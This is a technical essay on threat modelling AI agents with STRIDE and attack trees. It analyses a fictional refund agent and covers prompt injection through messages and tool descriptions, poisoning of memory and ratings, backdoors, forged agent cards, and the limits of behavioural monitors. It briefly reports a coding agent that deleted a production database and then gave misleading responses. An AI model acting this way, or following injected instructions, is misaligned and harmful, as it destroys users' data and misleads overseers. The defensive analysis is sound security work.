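# Adapting STRIDE and Attack Trees to AI Agents, Including Spoofing by Gradual Change of Behaviour

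## Background: STRIDE, attack trees and AI agents

STRIDE and attack trees are methods for working out in advance how someone might attack a computer system. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that dates from an internal Microsoft article in 1999. An attack tree is a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in the same year. Both methods come from a time when a program's code determined what the program did. In an AI agent, a model chooses actions, calls tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. The agent's behaviour depends on its training, what it has stored in memory and what it reads, so security engineers have begun to adapt the two methods. One problem they face is an agent that still holds valid credentials but whose behaviour an adversary has slowly changed.

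### What a threat model is for

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they could go after, how they might do it, and what would stop them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. The answers inform design decisions. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that a team there would ideally redesign the product to remove a threat. Otherwise, it used a standard defence, then (with caution) a defence of its own invention, and as a last resort accepted the risk.

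Security specialists can make a threat model alone or with the engineers building the system, or the engineers can make it themselves. Microsoft designed its method so that engineers could do it themselves, because specialists are scarce. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* adds that the people who build a feature understand it best. But most of those people are not security experts, so they needed a list of things to look for. Shostack, who ran the process, found that advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them, and compared it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef.

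### The six categories

In *The Threats To Our Products* (1999), Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg recommended that every Microsoft product team use STRIDE during the design phase, before looking for faults in the finished code. According to *20 Years of STRIDE*, the article ran in an internal journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade.

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, terms that people often use loosely. A threat is anything that might happen, maliciously or otherwise, that would harm the system. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. If a program sends passwords over a network unencrypted, the threat is that someone logs in as somebody else, the vulnerability is the missing encryption, and the attack is listening in on the network.

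Each of the six categories is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. Shostack (2007), in *stride chart*, set out the pairing that Microsoft taught its developers:

| Category | Property it violates | Example from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system knows who its users are | A web page imitates the log-on screen and collects the passwords that people type |
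| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | Someone alters a packet as it crosses an office network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: users cannot act and later deny it | A user deletes a sensitive file and denies it, and no log records the deletion |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see data | A company's website exposes its list of customers |
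| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | A flood of packets crashes a server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: users do only what their rights allow | A user with limited rights becomes an administrator |

The STRIDE categories overlap, but classifying threats neatly matters much less than finding them, which STRIDE helps people do. An intruder who spoofs an administrator can shut the system down, which is denial of service, and one who tampers with the security log makes repudiation possible. *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft guide to STRIDE by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes an attacker who deletes an entry from a list of authorised salespeople. It classes this as tampering, acknowledges that it could equally count as denial of service, and advises readers not to worry about the label.

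Kohnfelder and Garg also listed dangers that they thought software could not fully address. One was the rogue administrator, who turns legitimate and almost unlimited rights against the organisation. Another was "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted supplier violates its user's privacy requirements, deliberately or by accident. Neither danger requires forging an identity or gaining new rights, and the same difficulty arises with agents whose credentials are genuine.

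### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Before looking for the six kinds of threat, an analyst using Microsoft's method draws a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the flows between them. The analyst then adds trust boundaries, dotted lines that mark where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. For example, a trust boundary separates a salesperson's laptop from the company's central server. When analysing the server, the analyst assumes nothing about how the laptop will behave, because an attacker could replace the company's program on it with another one.

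Next, the analyst goes through the elements one at a time and asks which of the six threats apply to each. Microsoft called this "STRIDE per element", and supplied a chart of the threats that usually matter:

| Element | What it stands for | Threats to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | People, other systems and websites beyond the designers' control | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | Running code | All six |
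| Data flow | Information moving between other elements | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | Files and databases | The same three as for a data flow, plus repudiation if the store is a log |

Hernan and colleagues analysed a fictional firm whose sales staff send accounting files to a central server. Even a reduced version of the firm's system, with one salesperson, one collecting process, one database and the two data flows that join them, yields 2 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17 threats to consider. Many such threats prove harmless on inspection. For instance, spoofing the caller of a programming interface does not matter if the interface treats all callers alike. Checking the threats is still a lot of work, because a typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, according to Shostack.

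The method can reveal attacks that a quick reading of the design would miss. Hernan and colleagues considered tampering on the flow from the sales staff to the server and identified replay, in which someone sends a valid message a second time. A salesperson competing for a holiday in Hawaii could submit the same genuine figures twice, and both copies would pass a check on the sender's identity.

It is harder to say how well these methods work. Hernan and colleagues reported that in nearly every case their method exposed a design problem that might otherwise have been found much later. This is encouraging, but they built the method themselves and did not compare it with any other. They acknowledged that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and warned that components which are each safe from spoofing may not stay safe when combined. The chart of threats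 per element also has a narrow basis. It came from an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities, and Shostack did not claim that it applied universally, describing it as focused on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issued updates. Anyone who applies it to AI agents needs to check it again.

### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a list of threats, but an attacker usually needs several steps, and some routes are much cheaper than others. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to draw these routes and compare them. Engineers at Bell Laboratories had earlier drawn very similar diagrams, called threat trees. In an attack tree, the root is the attacker's goal, the nodes below it are subgoals, and the leaves are actions that the analyst does not break down further.

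Branches join at either OR nodes or AND nodes. An OR node is achieved when any one of its children is achieved. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal or having arranged a faulty installation. An AND node requires all its children. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief must listen to the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

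The analyst then gives each leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and works upwards. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose. An AND node takes the sum of its children. The following small tree, for an intruder who wants to get into an office, uses figures from *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025):

- Get into the office (AND)
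  - Pass the turnstile (OR)
    - Forge a badge: $100
    - Distract the guard: $30
  - Get through the office door (OR)
    - Forge a badge: $100
    - Sneak in: $80

An intruder can get past both the turnstile and the door for $100 by forging one badge that opens both. Schneier's rule gives the root a higher cost of $110, the sum of the cheapest way past the turnstile ($30) and the cheapest way through the door ($80). Under the rule, using the badge for both would count as two purchases, because "forge a badge" appears twice in the tree. To get the right figure, the analyst lists every set of leaves that would achieve the goal, counts each leaf once, and takes the cheapest set. Here the choice is between the badge alone at $100 and the distraction plus sneaking in at $110.

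A finished tree also helps a defender decide what to spend money on. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a successful bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, the cost of hiring thugs to threaten the person. A defence against one attack can therefore raise the attacker's minimum cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack. The cheapest attack also depends on the attacker, since organised criminals will consider blackmail but bored graduate students usually will not.

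The two methods work together. Microsoft's engineers kept ready-made threat trees for each STRIDE threat against each type of element, and used the leaves as leading questions. These questions led to the discovery of the replay attack on the sales figures.

### The parts of an AI agent

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines agents as programs that interact with their environment and take self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. Current agents are built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights that developers set by training it on examples. The developer or the company running the agent also writes instructions that give its goal and limits. Memory holds the text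 of the current task and, in many agents, notes or documents kept between tasks. The agent can use tools to search the web, run code, query a database, send messages or make payments. It may also hand work to other agents or take work from them.

These parts operate in a loop of reading, deciding and acting. For example, an agent that handles refund requests reads a customer's email, and the model decides to look up the order. A tool returns the order record, which is added to the model's input. The model then decides to issue the refund, a payment tool carries it out, and the agent saves a note about the customer before turning to the next email. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, stresses that an attack can spread through this loop far from where it entered. A malicious document can distort the model's reasoning, leave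 a false entry in memory, and cause an unauthorised action in a later task.

Four terms are needed to describe how such an agent behaves and how an attacker can interfere with it.

An agent's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each situation, which researchers write as π(a | s) for action *a* and situation *s*. If an agent grants nine in ten disputed refunds, then π(refund | dispute) = 0.9. The policy describes the whole agent, so changing its weights, instructions, memory or tools can alter it.

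Prompt injection means putting instructions into text an agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user or operator. It works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material joined in one input. For instance, a customer might email a refund agent instructions to send its customer list to an outside address.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs to control only part of the data and acts before the model goes into use.

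A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier produce a label chosen by the attacker. Tests that don't include the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

### The assumption of fixed behaviour

Both methods assume that a component will keep behaving as it did when it was analysed, which seldom needed stating for ordinary software. A circle on a data flow diagram represents a piece of code, and the analyst's conclusions about it hold as long as the code and its surroundings stay the same. Analyses still need updating. Schneier expected the values in a tree to change as attacks became easier, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends continuous refinement over a single delivery. But with ordinary software, an event such as a new version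 or a new connection to the internet usually signals that the analysis needs review.

An agent may change without any such event. Microsoft observes on its security blog that threat modelling developed around known code paths and predictable outputs, whereas a generative model can respond differently to the same input. Randomness alone is manageable. If the refund agent grants 90% of disputed claims both this month and next, its policy is stable and an analyst can measure it with enough trials. The assumption fails when that rate changes, perhaps because the developer retrains the model on recent conversations or because notes accumulate in memory. The diagram would still show the same circle, arrows and credentials, but it might have become much easier to talk the agent into a false refund.

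Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the older methods. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) judges STRIDE and PASTA, a seven-step method centred on business risk, inadequate for agents because they model every architecture as static. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) also finds that traditional threat modelling translates poorly to the failures of machine learning, but it keeps the six categories and reinterprets them, so that tampering, for example, includes the contamination of training data. The verdict in *Securing Agentic AI* seems too harsh, because an agent still has files, accounts and network connections to which the six questions apply as before. Nothing in STRIDE prevents a team from repeating the analysis either, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends ongoing work for these systems. The older methods do have a narrower gap, since neither STRIDE nor an attack tree includes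 a step for noticing that a component's behaviour has changed when its design has not.

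## Drawing an agent so that it can be analysed

STRIDE only covers what the analyst has drawn. The four standard symbols (outside parties, processes, data stores and flows) can describe an agent, and engineers already use them for systems built around language models. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small company's software for reading customers' emails and writing market reports. The paper's diagram has 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows, and three of the processes use a language model. Microsoft's chart would give 4 + 60 + 21 + 81 = 166 threats to consider. The symbols also leave out several things that determine how an agent behaves, which is a harder problem than the number of threats.

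### A first sketch of the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent belongs to an online shop. It reads customers' messages, looks up orders, keeps notes, issues refunds through a payment provider and checks deliveries with a courier's tracking tool. Each week the shop retrains the model on logged conversations, using customers' ratings to choose which replies the model should learn to imitate.

The shop is fictional, but companies do retrain customer-service models in much this way. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at Airbnb in which a model suggests two replies to a customer, and a support worker marks the better one and records whether they used it. Software filters these judgements, retrains the models, tests them and redeploys them. Airbnb tried this with 40 support staff on more than 5,000 cases. Updates used to take three months, and the new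 pipeline produces one every week. The refund agent is more exposed than Airbnb's system because its feedback comes from customers instead of employees, and nobody chooses between its replies before it acts.

A team used to ordinary software might draw the customer, the payment provider and the courier as outside parties, the agent as one process, and the order database, the memory and the conversation log as data stores, with a trust boundary between the shop and the outside parties. This sketch is accurate, but it doesn't show most of the ways someone could change the agent's behaviour.

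### Splitting the agent at its input and its actions

On an ordinary diagram, a trust boundary crosses an arrow, and everything that arrives along that arrow gets the same degree of trust. The refund agent's model, however, receives the shop's refund rules and a customer's message in one piece of text, so the boundary runs through the model's input. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A program can send commands and user data to a database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces the boundary.

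The analyst can show this by replacing the single "agent" circle with three processes. A prompt builder assembles the input, the model proposes an action, and a tool dispatcher carries it out. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) uses this layout, with one trust boundary at the prompt builder and another at the dispatcher. User messages, retrieved documents, old memories and tool results all cross the first boundary. The sketch also needs the support manager who writes the agent's instructions and a data store to hold them.

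The dispatcher is the easier place to add a defence, because ordinary code can check an action before it happens. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, recommends treating the model's output like code from an untrusted source. David C also puts more weight on safeguards outside the model than on filtering its input, and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under that rule, a refund agent that has read a customer's message could look up only that customer's orders. The dispatcher could also refuse any refund larger than the price paid. Neither check would catch an undeserved refund on a genuine order, because the shop relies on the model to judge whether a refund is deserved.

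### Drawing the model's weights as a data store

The model is a process, but its weights also store some of its training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted personal information from language models, and gigabytes of verbatim training text from systems including ChatGPT. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) exclude attacks on a model's internals from *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, arguing that agents do not make such attacks fundamentally worse. That is reasonable for an agent that runs on a bought model, but the refund agent's model is trained partly on recent conversations containing names, addresses and complaints, and any customer can question it.

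The analyst therefore draws the weights as a data store beside the model. This adds no new STRIDE categories, since Microsoft's chart already assigns all six to a process, but it does require an arrow from the training job, which writes the weights. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) traces such dependencies from one component to the next. An attacker who can change the training data at will can influence the model, but has less control over it than one who can change the weights directly.

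Many companies can't draw how their model was trained, because a supplier trained it out of their sight. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that one method's focus on attacks against models seemed less relevant to the company they studied, which bought its models. A bought model can still contain a backdoor, so the diagram should show the supplier as an outside party with an arrow into the weights. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to write down and justify their assumptions about components they cannot inspect.

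### Recording tools that can change

An agent may acquire a tool that isn't in the diagram. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent's software request a list of the tools a server offers and lets the server announce when that list changes. Since a revision in July, described in Model Context Protocol (2026), the list no longer varies between connections, but servers can still announce changes to it, according to the protocol's developer documentation.

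Even a fixed set of tools can bring in new text. Each tool has a description, which goes into the model's input to explain how to use the tool. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit the description can add to the input. An intruder at the courier could add a line to the tracking tool's description telling the model to refund late parcels without checking the order. To show this route, the analyst draws the tool list as a data store, with an arrow in from the courier and an arrow out to the prompt builder. If the shop also approves each change to the list, a new tool becomes as noticeable as a new version of ordinary software.

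A diagram alone will not keep track of all these outside components. None of the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried had symbols for items such as third-party machine-learning libraries. Chu proposes an inventory that records the model's version, the source of its training data, and a hash of the instructions and of each tool. A hash is a short code that changes whenever the contents do. The inventory is not yet a standard, but the shop could compare it with the running system to see when its diagram is out of date.

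### Adding the training pipeline

An arrow on a data flow diagram does not show how soon the data takes effect or how long the effect lasts. A customer's message affects the refund agent within seconds, but a rating has no effect until the shop retrains the model. Zhao and colleagues got better results when they continued training from the previous version on a mixture of old and new data than when they used new data alone. If the shop does the same, ratings from one week can influence every later version.

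The full diagram continues past the conversation log to a filter that selects conversations, a training set, the training job, and a release test with its own stored test cases. A diagram of the deployed system alone would stop at the log and show only auditors reading it. In Airbnb's pipeline, an automatic filter removed 34.5% of the examples before the model that writes replies was due to be trained. That filter looked for inconsistent or poorly supported judgements, which is a different task from detecting deliberately misleading ratings.

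The shop should put the log and the training job in separate trust boundaries, not together in one marked "internal". *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, drew eight trust boundaries and assumed that flows inside any one of them were secure. It gave data logging and model management separate boundaries, so a flow between them would count as a possible attack path. If the shop used a single internal boundary, the same assumption would hide the route from a customer's rating to the model.

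The finished diagram has five outside parties, which are the customer, support manager, payment provider, courier and model supplier. Its six processes are the prompt builder, model, tool dispatcher, filter, training job and release test. Its eight data stores are the instructions, memory, order database, tool list, conversation log, training set, weights and test cases. The flows below cross five trust boundaries: the shop's edge, the model's input, the model's actions, the entry to training, and the release of a new version.

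| Flow | What it carries | Trust boundary | Earliest effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer → prompt builder | Messages and attachments | Shop's edge, input | Same conversation |
| Support manager → instructions → prompt builder | Goal and company rules on refunds | None | Next conversation |
| Courier → tool list → prompt builder | Tool descriptions | Shop's edge, input | When the list updates |
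| Prompt builder → model | All the text, joined together | None left to enforce | Same conversation |
| Model → tool dispatcher | Proposed replies and actions | Actions | Same conversation |
| Tool dispatcher ↔ order database, payment provider, courier | Lookups, refunds, tracking results | Shop's edge for the provider and courier | Same conversation |
| Tool dispatcher → prompt builder | Results from tools | Input | Same conversation |
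| Tool dispatcher → memory → prompt builder | Notes about customers | Input | A later conversation |
| Tool dispatcher → customer | Replies | Shop's edge | None directly |
| Customer and tool dispatcher → conversation log | Ratings, transcripts, actions taken | Shop's edge for ratings | After retraining |
| Conversation log → filter → training set → training job | Selected conversations and ratings | Entry to training | Next release, often a week later |
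| Model supplier → weights | The original model | Shop's edge | Next release |
| Weights ↔ training job | Last week's weights in, new weights out | None | Next release |
| Support manager → test cases → release test ← weights | Test questions and the new version | None | Decides whether the release happens |
| Weights → model | The approved version | Release | Next conversation |

Leaving out the retraining side would remove 29 of the 71 threats that Microsoft's chart gives for the elements, not counting the flows. Those 29 belong to the model supplier and the processes and stores used for retraining. The table also shows that a rating can reach the weights without crossing the boundary at the model's input, so a filter that checks live messages for prompt injection is in the wrong place to examine it.

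### The Layered Attack Surface Model

A diagram marked with delays shows when a flow can first take effect, but an attack may wait much longer. Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model, from April 2026, places attacks on a grid according to the part of the agent they target and how long they take to do harm. Other frameworks, such as MAESTRO, also divide agents into layers. Chu's seven apply to the refund agent as follows:

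| Layer | What it covers | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Trained weights | The weights and the weekly retraining |
| Cognitive | Planning and reasoning about the current task | The choice to refund, refuse or ask for evidence |
| Memory | Stored notes and retrieved documents | Notes about customers |
| Tool execution | Calls to tools and their results | The dispatcher, order records and tracking results |
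| Coordination | Messages between agents | Nothing, unless another agent takes difficult cases |
| Ecosystem | Outside models, software and tools | The supplier's model and the courier's tool |
| Governance | Logs, oversight and responsibility | The conversation log and approval of releases |

The grid's four time classes sort attacks by the delay between planting and harm. In class T1, both happen in a single call to the model. In T2, the harm comes later in the same session. In T3, the attacker plants something in the agent's memory, and it takes effect in another session. Chu's example is a help-desk agent that receives a PDF receipt containing microscopic text. The text is an instruction to remember to approve a certain user's refunds above $500 without verification. Six weeks later the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000, and each session's log looks routine.

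Class T4 covers attacks that have no connection to sessions. Chu divides it into dormant attacks, such as a backdoor in the weights that stays inactive until its trigger appears, and drift, in which behaviour shifts with accumulated experience and there is no single planted item to find. An attacker who slowly misleads the refund agent through ratings fits neither description well. The attacker plants data on purpose, as with a backdoor, but the behaviour needs no trigger and changes a little each week. Chu argues that monitoring behaviour cannot reveal a backdoor before its trigger appears but can reveal drift if there are enough records. The attack through ratings resembles drift in that respect.

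Chu sorted 116 papers onto the grid and found that 7 of its 28 cells had no defences. These were the foundation layer at T2, T3 and T4, tool execution and coordination at T4, and the ecosystem at T3 and T4. Weekly retraining of the refund agent falls in the foundation layer at T4. Chu reports documented attacks in only three of the seven cells. This looks like an undercount, because the survey's own table lists papers in six of them, including work on training-time backdoors in the foundation layer at T4.

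The number of cells without defences is also uncertain. The survey included only 18 papers on defences, one person did all the sorting, and Chu elsewhere recommends several measures against dormant backdoors in the foundation layer. The empty cells are better evidence that little research has been done than that the attacks can't be stopped. Progress will be hard to measure because none of the ten security benchmarks Chu examined tests attacks in T3 or T4.

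### How much the theorem depends on "confined"

Chu also states a theorem: a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The control must be "pure", meaning that its alerts depend only on data from its own layer. The attack must be confined (Chu's word is "localized"), meaning that it leaves the data in every other layer unchanged in distribution. Under these conditions,

P(alert | attack) = P(alert | no attack).

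The proof takes one step. The control receives the same distribution of data with or without the attack, so it raises alerts equally often.

Few harmful attacks are confined in this sense. Suppose misleading ratings raise π(refund | dispute) from 0.90 to 0.95. The attack changes the weights, but it also changes which refunds reach the tool dispatcher. A monitor there could raise an alert whenever the agent grants refunds in more than 372 of 400 disputes. If the disputes are independent, this would happen less than 2% of the time before the attack and about 95% of the time after it. Because these probabilities differ, the attack is not confined and the theorem does not apply.

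The same reasoning covers any attack that works through the agent's actions, because such an attack gains nothing unless it changes at least one of them. The theft of a copy of the weights can stay confined, and so can a backdoor until its trigger appears. Chu's proof explicitly sets aside training's effects on the model's reasoning. Chu also recommends monitoring at the governance layer to detect drift, which can only work if drift shows up outside the layer where it began.

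A control cannot detect an attack that does not change the control's inputs. This narrower result still holds because the proof does not use the condition on the remaining layers. An analyst can apply it to the diagram by finding the arrows that each control reads and checking whether the attack would change what they carry. Misleading ratings would change the refunds that the monitor counts but not the agent's credentials, so a credential check would receive the same valid key before and after the retraining.

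## Applying the six STRIDE categories to an agent

After drawing the diagram, the analyst can ask the six STRIDE questions about each element. Many ordinary threats still apply to the refund agent. Someone could log in with a customer's stolen password, edit the order database or flood the website with traffic. But analysts traditionally use these questions to find ways people could gain access or rights they should not have, and many attacks on agents need neither. Any customer may write to the refund agent, and a message alone can change what it does.

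*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists 17 threats to agents. It describes STRIDE as rooted in traditional vulnerabilities and needing to be expanded or mapped to AI vulnerabilities. The version below keeps the six categories but changes what the analyst asks under each.

| Category | Classical question | Question for an agent |
|---|---|---|
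| Spoofing | Can someone pretend to be a user or a server? | Can someone pose as this agent or another one, hold many identities at once, or use credentials lent to the agent? |
| Tampering | Can someone change data or code without permission? | Who can change anything that steers the agent, including by writing where the system lets them write? |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny an action because no log records it? | Can the shop show what led the agent to act, and who answers for it? |
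| Information disclosure | Can someone read data they have no right to see? | What private data can the agent read during a task, and through which replies and tool calls could it leave? |
| Denial of service | Can someone make the system unavailable? | Can one request make the agent repeat work, run up costs or use up a reviewer's time? |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone gain rights they should not have? | Can someone get the agent to use its own rights for them? |

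### Spoofing

For the refund agent, the classical spoofing threats are stolen customer passwords and a server posing as the courier. An agent adds more identities to check, because it logs in to other services and may work with other companies' agents.

Suppose the courier replaces its tracking tool with an agent. The two agents could communicate through Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google for agents built by different organisations. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a connection begins. The refund agent downloads the courier's "Agent Card", a file at a standard location on the courier's website. The card lists what the courier's agent can do, where to send tasks and how to log in. The refund agent then logs in and sends a task.

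An attacker can publish a forged card on a lookalike domain. A client that trusts the card will send its tasks, and the customers' details in them, to the attacker's server. Encryption and a login do not help, because the forged card supplies both the address and the login method. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a similar attack within a group of agents, where the attacker registers a fake member using a copy of a real member's description. The shop can guard against both attacks by keeping its own list of approved agents and their keys.

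One person can also hold many genuine accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, classify this as spoofing even though each identity is valid. If a fraudster opens 500 customer accounts, each one will pass a login check. The shop retrains its model on customers' ratings, so 500 accounts influence it far more than one would. Ramil and colleagues propose tying each agent's identity cryptographically to a human who answers for it, which would hinder a Sybil attack only where human identities are hard to fake. The shop could instead count only ratings attached to paid orders, although a fraudster who gets refunds would recover the money.

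The refund agent also holds a key for issuing refunds through the payment provider. A thief who copies the key can issue refunds without contacting the model or passing the tool dispatcher's checks. OWASP gives the example of a long-lived key that an attacker finds in badly configured cloud storage and can use until someone revokes or replaces it. The shop therefore needs both refund limits at the payment provider and keys that expire quickly.

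OWASP also recommends using a second model to profile an agent's behaviour and spot impostors. This profiling might fail against another attack on the same list, in which a rogue agent imitates the real one's style and decisions. Identity checks alone would not reveal behavioural spoofing, because in that attack the genuine agent uses its own key.

### Tampering

Classical tampering remains a danger to agents. In March 2026, the public release of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models, contained malicious code for three hours. The package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

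The analyst also needs to examine what steers the agent's behaviour, which in the refund agent is the instructions, tool descriptions, memory and weights. Different people and programs produce each of these, so they need different checks.

Only the support manager should edit the instructions, so the shop can compare their hash with that of the approved version. This check can't detect a malicious instruction in the approved version itself, so someone also needs to read each change before approving it. OWASP reports that an attacker added a prompt to the source code of Amazon's coding assistant, Q, instructing it to wipe the user's system. Amazon published the update without noticing the prompt, which did not work as intended. A hash check would have passed because the prompt was part of the release.

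Tool descriptions come from outside the shop, but the shop can approve each version in the same way. It cannot approve a tool's results this way, because they differ on every call. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who plants data so that a GitHub tool's output includes suggested next steps. The agent treats these as guidance and carries them out with its own credentials.

Memory is harder to protect because the agent keeps adding to it. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel agent until its memory records charter flights as free. In another, false refund rules enter a memory shared by several customer-service agents, which all start to follow them. Neither example requires breaking into the memory. A hash doesn't help, because the memory is supposed to change. The shop could instead record where each note came from and have the dispatcher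 take refund limits only from the instructions. These controls matter more as companies rely more on memory to adapt their agents. Sotiropoulos warns that this shift moves risks from controlled training into the running system.

A hash of the weights shows that the running file is the one the training job produced, but not whether the training data had been manipulated. A company that uses a rented model over the internet cannot compare the file at all. Ramil and colleagues treat secretly replacing a model as tampering. They criticise an earlier scheme that relied on an outside issuer to vouch for the model's hash, because an attacker who compromised the issuer could get a replacement approved. Their scheme also compares the agent's measured behaviour with that of the declared model.

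### Repudiation

Suppose the log shows that the refund agent paid $60 on order 1182 at 14:05. This answers the classical question, because the log records the action and the account that took it. But the same account appears on every refund, so an investigator cannot tell from the entry whether a customer's message, an old note, a changed tool description or last week's retraining led to this one.

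OWASP calls this threat "Repudiation & Untraceability", and its main remedy is a signed log that nobody can alter. But signing the log doesn't help to find a cause that nobody recorded. To trace the refund, the shop would need to log the whole text the model received, the source of each part, the versions of the weights and tool list, and both the action the model proposed and the one the dispatcher carried out.

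With that record, the shop could rerun the case, leaving out one part at a time. If the model grants the refund in 19 of 20 runs with an old note and in 2 of 20 without it, the note almost certainly made the difference. One run of each would not be enough, because the model can respond differently to the same input. To rerun old cases, the shop would have to keep old versions of the weights. The fuller log would also be worth stealing, so the shop would have to protect it.

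A model's explanation of why it acted can be unreliable. Sotiropoulos describes how a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion.

An agent's owner may also deny responsibility for the agent's actions. Ramil and colleagues define repudiation this way, and propose a signed, time-limited grant of authority that names the owner. The refund agent plainly belongs to the shop, but the shop would want such a grant from the courier before acting on what the courier's agent reports.

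### Information disclosure

An analyst who asks who could read the order database will list the shop's staff, possible intruders and the agent. The analyst also has to ask where the agent could send what it reads, which is easy to overlook because the agent has a good reason to read the database.

Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to someone in a company. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the instructions tell Copilot to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. Copilot can do this with the recipient's permissions, so the action passes an access check.

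An agent may leak data by combining tools that are each safe on their own. In an OWASP example, an attacker gets a customer-service agent to extract the records of valuable customers with one tool and email them out with another. To find such routes, the analyst can pair each source of private information with each outside recipient. The refund agent has four sources (the instructions, the order database, the memory and the weights) and three recipients (the customer, the payment provider and the courier), which makes 12 pairs to check.

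Some pairs are easy to block. A note about a customer could reach the courier inside a tracking request, unless the tracking tool accepts only a parcel number. Replies to customers are harder to restrict because they are free text, so the shop has to limit what the agent can read, for instance to the records of the customer it is answering.

### Denial of service

Limiting how many messages each customer can send protects an agent from overload much less than it protects an ordinary website, because a single message can start a long chain of work for the agent. OWASP lists attacks that trap an agent in endless self-review or use up its quota of calls to an outside service.

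The cost can grow much faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) to the input, and the model reads the whole input again at every step. After *n* steps it has read

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n(n + 1) tokens.

A normal refund that takes 6 steps uses 21,000 tokens. A message that makes the agent look up the same parcel for 200 steps uses 20.1 million, about 957 times more than the refund. Many suppliers charge less for text that the model has already processed, which reduces the bill but does not remove the problem. The website would stay up, so a monitor that checks only availability would raise no alarm.

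The remedy is to cap the steps and spending for each task. The shop should also cap them for each customer, because one attacker could use up a shared budget and shut out everyone else.

An attacker can also overload human reviewers. If the refund agent passes difficult cases to the support manager, an attacker could send hundreds of them. OWASP lists this as a separate threat, in which overloaded reviewers start approving requests without proper scrutiny. The agent then keeps working without an effective human check.

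### Elevation of privilege

Elevation of privilege classically covers cases such as a customer becoming an administrator. In a confused deputy attack, the customer's rights stay the same, but the attacker gets a program with greater rights (the deputy) to use them on the attacker's behalf. OWASP gives the example of an agent that is allowed to query a database and runs a query that the person asking could not have run themselves.

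The deputy may also have been given its rights by accident. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub key. While handing over a task, it passes the key to a coordinating agent that should have had fewer rights. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and the agent uses the key to delete a private repository or make it public. GitHub accepts the request because the key is valid.

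One defence is the rule that David C passes on, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it processes:

allowed actions = agent's rights ∩ requester's rights.

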